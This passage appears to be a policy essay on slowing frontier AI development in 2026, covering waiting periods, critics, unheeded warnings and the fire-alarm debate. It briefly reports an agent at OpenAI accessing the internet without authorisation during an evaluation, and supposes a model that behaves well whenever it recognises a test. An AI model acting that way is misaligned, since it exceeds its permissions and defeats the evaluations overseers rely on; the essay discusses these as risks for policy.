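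The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these steps would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The waiting periods would do more if companies applied them to every new model:

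| Wait before a new model can help with research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The pretraining delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers can also keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, during a waiting period. Their estimate of the delay to superintelligence (ASI) comes from the AI Futures Project's model, so it does not independently support Lifland's figures. They also quote Amodei's hope in September that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two". None of these measures would come close to that, although the proposed law would allow an agency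 to lengthen the wait substantially.

Besides the benefit of delay, a waiting period gives evaluators time to examine a model before it influences its successors, but 14 days may be too short for that. At OpenAI, almost eight weeks passed between an agent's first unauthorised use of the internet and the alert that led to a full investigation.

Some critics think the proposals are far too weak. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and compares Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85 km/h. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

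David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects from the other side. Axios reported in December that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he had complained in October that a bill written by Anthropic would cover every model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations and would eventually include most start-ups. His objection has some merit, because a fixed limit covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. But Congress could address it by raising the limit over time while keeping the waiting period.

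The charge of self-interest is harder to settle, because a rule can benefit the company that proposed it and also reduce risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Lifland wants much stricter limits than Amodei does, but still supports the proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators.

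Sacks prefers product liability to government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability has the advantage that officials don't have to predict anything. Companies that expect to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to look for it in advance. However, a company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so liability is a weaker deterrent against catastrophes than against ordinary harm.

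### Why warnings go unheeded

Even a good warning is useless if nobody acts on it. Monnier and colleagues describe why warnings of armed conflict often get no response. Officials and donors ask for more certainty before they act, and crises already under way take up their attention and money. Institutions have overlapping responsibilities and no agreed point at which they must respond. In some places, nobody has the staff or equipment to act quickly. A forecast of violence may also not show its cause, so officials don't know what to do.

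One remedy is for officials to agree in advance how they will respond and how much certainty they need before acting. The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the United Nations, helps design aid programmes that release money automatically when a forecast passes a set level. In the Philippines, the trigger is a probability of more than 50% that a typhoon will damage 80,000 houses in a particular area.

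In 2022 the Centre reviewed whether the same approach could work for war. It found that conflict models predicted new outbreaks too poorly to trigger aid by themselves, and that a forecast of deaths was a poor guide to how many people would need help. So officials who ignore a conflict warning are not always being careless.

AI developers could use automatic triggers for some events, even without a good forecast. For example, a rule that any unauthorised internet access stops the run would have taken the decision away from OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the evaluation continue in June 2026. The rule would also have stopped some harmless runs, but restarting an evaluation is easy.

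### The fire-alarm debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people would fail to respond to advanced AI for a social reason. In his view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He cited a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. At that rate, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups of three, but someone did so in only 38%.

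Yudkowsky predicted that no event would serve as an alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He expected that experts would keep disagreeing about how near it was, and that people who expressed concern would risk looking foolish until it was too late. He also pointed out that even inventors misjudge their own progress. Wilbur Wright guessed that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it.

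Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. People in a smoky room may stay because they take others' calm as evidence of safety, rather than because they fear embarrassment. Grace argued that many smaller signals can gradually make concern acceptable, and that people have often acted on serious risks without a single decisive event.

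We can use the events of 2026 to compare these views. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) notes that opinion articles in major American newspapers were also calling for action.

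Political leaders were less convinced. Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that companies were responsible for making AI safe. But Amodei writes that the White House has arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and has recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators. Parekh also reports that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

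This record supports Grace on the social question. By September, executives and more than a thousand employees could express serious concern in public. The breaches, the rapid progress in mathematics and the staff warnings all contributed to this, and no single event was responsible. But Yudkowsky was right that experts and officials would continue to disagree about the danger. Even after concern became respectable, there was no agreement on what to do, and the steps Anthropic took on its own were small. Yudkowsky's prediction also covers the whole period until AGI arrives, so the events of 2026 can be evidence against it without settling whether it is right.

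Governments need to be quick as well as willing to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A government that takes two years to pass a law will be regulating models several generations old unless it decides in advance how the rules should tighten.

### False alarms and waiting

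Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cause $50 billion of damage, and delaying the release by two months for more tests would cost $2 billion. Releasing the model now has an expected cost of $5 billion, so the developer should wait if the tests are certain to reveal any danger, even though nine out of ten such delays will turn out to be unnecessary.

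The value of waiting depends on what share of dangerous models the tests detect. If they detect half, the delay prevents an expected 2.5 billion dollars of damage, barely more than it costs. If they detect one in five, it prevents 1 billion, which is less than it costs. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could make the extra two months almost worthless. Better tests therefore strengthen the case for slowing down, and without them a delay may do little more than postpone the risk.

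Unnecessary caution can also lead to deaths. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. These losses are easy to overlook because the people a faster release would have helped usually never find out.

A company can end a two-month delay as soon as the results justify it, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. When the evidence is weak, that difference favours a short delay over an irreversible release. Some restrictions are also hard to reverse, and a licensing system may be hard to abolish even if the danger proves exaggerated. Legislators can limit that risk by giving a restriction an expiry date, so that its supporters have to justify it again with whatever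 evidence has appeared since.
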